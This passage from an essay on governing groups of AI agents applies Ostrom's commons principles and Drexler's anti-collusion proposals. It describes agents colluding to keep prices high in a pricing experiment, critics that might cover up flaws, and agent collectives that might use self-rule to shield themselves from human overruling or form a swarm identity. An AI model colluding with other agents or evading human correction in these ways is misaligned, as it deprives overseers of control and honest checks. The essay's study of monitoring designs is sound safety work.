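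Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, proposes that firms with AI agents adopt rules of this kind. He treats Ostrom's principles as mechanisms that change the interactions within a group so that cooperation pays. He also extends the Price equation to include separate terms for selection among a firm's people and selection among its AI agents, and terms for how the success of each relates to the performance of the other. Separating the two kinds of selection is useful because a firm could outperform its competitors while selection inside it favoured agents that its staff would be better off without.

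Five of Ostrom's principles would translate roughly as follows.

| Principle | In a village | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only citizens may graze cows | Only listed agents may use a resource |
| Monitoring | Users or their officials watch the pasture | Agents can see one another's use of the resource |
| Graduated sanctions | A small fine, then larger ones | A short pause, then a longer one, then removal |
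| A say in the rules | Users help to change them | Agents can point out rules that don't work |
| Freedom from outside interference | The state lets users organise themselves | People keep the right to overrule the agents |

Graduated sanctions protect agents that make honest mistakes. Suppose an agent accidentally breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks. If agents are removed after one violation, it has a 63% chance of being removed within 100 tasks. If they are removed only after three, the chance is about 8%. An agent that breaks the rule every time would still be removed after three tasks. Rules like these might have prevented the failure of the shared job queue in Anthropic's experiment.

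Ostrom's villages, however, managed the pasture for the villagers' own benefit. A cartel can follow the same principles, with clear membership, close monitoring of prices and penalties for sellers that undercut the others, and leave its customers worse off. The July agents already had owners, holds and vetoes. Effective sanctions would have made them better organised but would not have changed their bad plan.

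That is why the last row of the table reverses Ostrom's principle. She found that communities did better when governments let them make their own rules, but a collective of agents might use that freedom to protect itself from people. Ostrom also recommended nesting small organisations inside larger ones, and a similar arrangement could let agents settle disputes over files and queues while people decided what the collective was for. This seems workable when humans don't mind who wins a dispute. It wouldn't help when the agents agree with one another but disagree with us, and someone outside the collective would still have to notice when that happens.

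### Keeping agents' interests apart

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, would rather prevent agents from acquiring a common interest. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could consist of many services with limited tasks instead of one agent with broad goals. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he argued that people could use several powerful but untrustworthy systems to check one another if the setup made collusion difficult.

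For example, one system might propose a design for a power station while others looked for flaws in it. The critics would come from different developers and have different training, and each would earn rewards only for finding flaws. A critic that covered up a flaw would therefore lose a reward, and it couldn't count on the other critics to stay silent. Drexler's approach also addresses the weakness of relying on informers, since systems that differ are less likely to make the same decision.

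Separate rewards alone don't guarantee that agents will police each other. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game each had their own profits to maximise, but they still kept prices high together because they all gained from it. Two critics rewarded for each flaw they find have less to gain from agreeing to stay silent, unless the design lets them gain in some other way. The agents' rewards need to conflict on the specific matter that people want policed.

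Agents may also come to identify with a group whatever their rewards were in training. *The Artificial Self*, by Douglas and colleagues, found that a language model can identify with its weights, its persona or the single running instance. Talking with someone who holds a particular theory of AI identity can change which of these the model identifies with, and that change affects how it behaves. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that an identity as part of a swarm could have spread through the July message board as each agent's messages influenced the next agent. Nobody has established that it did, but critics from rival companies might similarly start to think of themselves as one team if they talked for long enough.

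Drexler's supporters can reply that critics don't need to talk for long, because each can judge a proposal separately and keep no memory of earlier cases. That gives a group identity little chance to form and leaves no opportunity to return favours. But the critics also lose the benefits of discussion, and may miss flaws that agents can see only by combining what they know, so the arrangement suits judging finished work better than producing it. Researchers could measure how much the separation matters by planting known flaws in a set of designs, then comparing how many flaws critics report in groups that talk freely over many cases and in groups whose members work alone.
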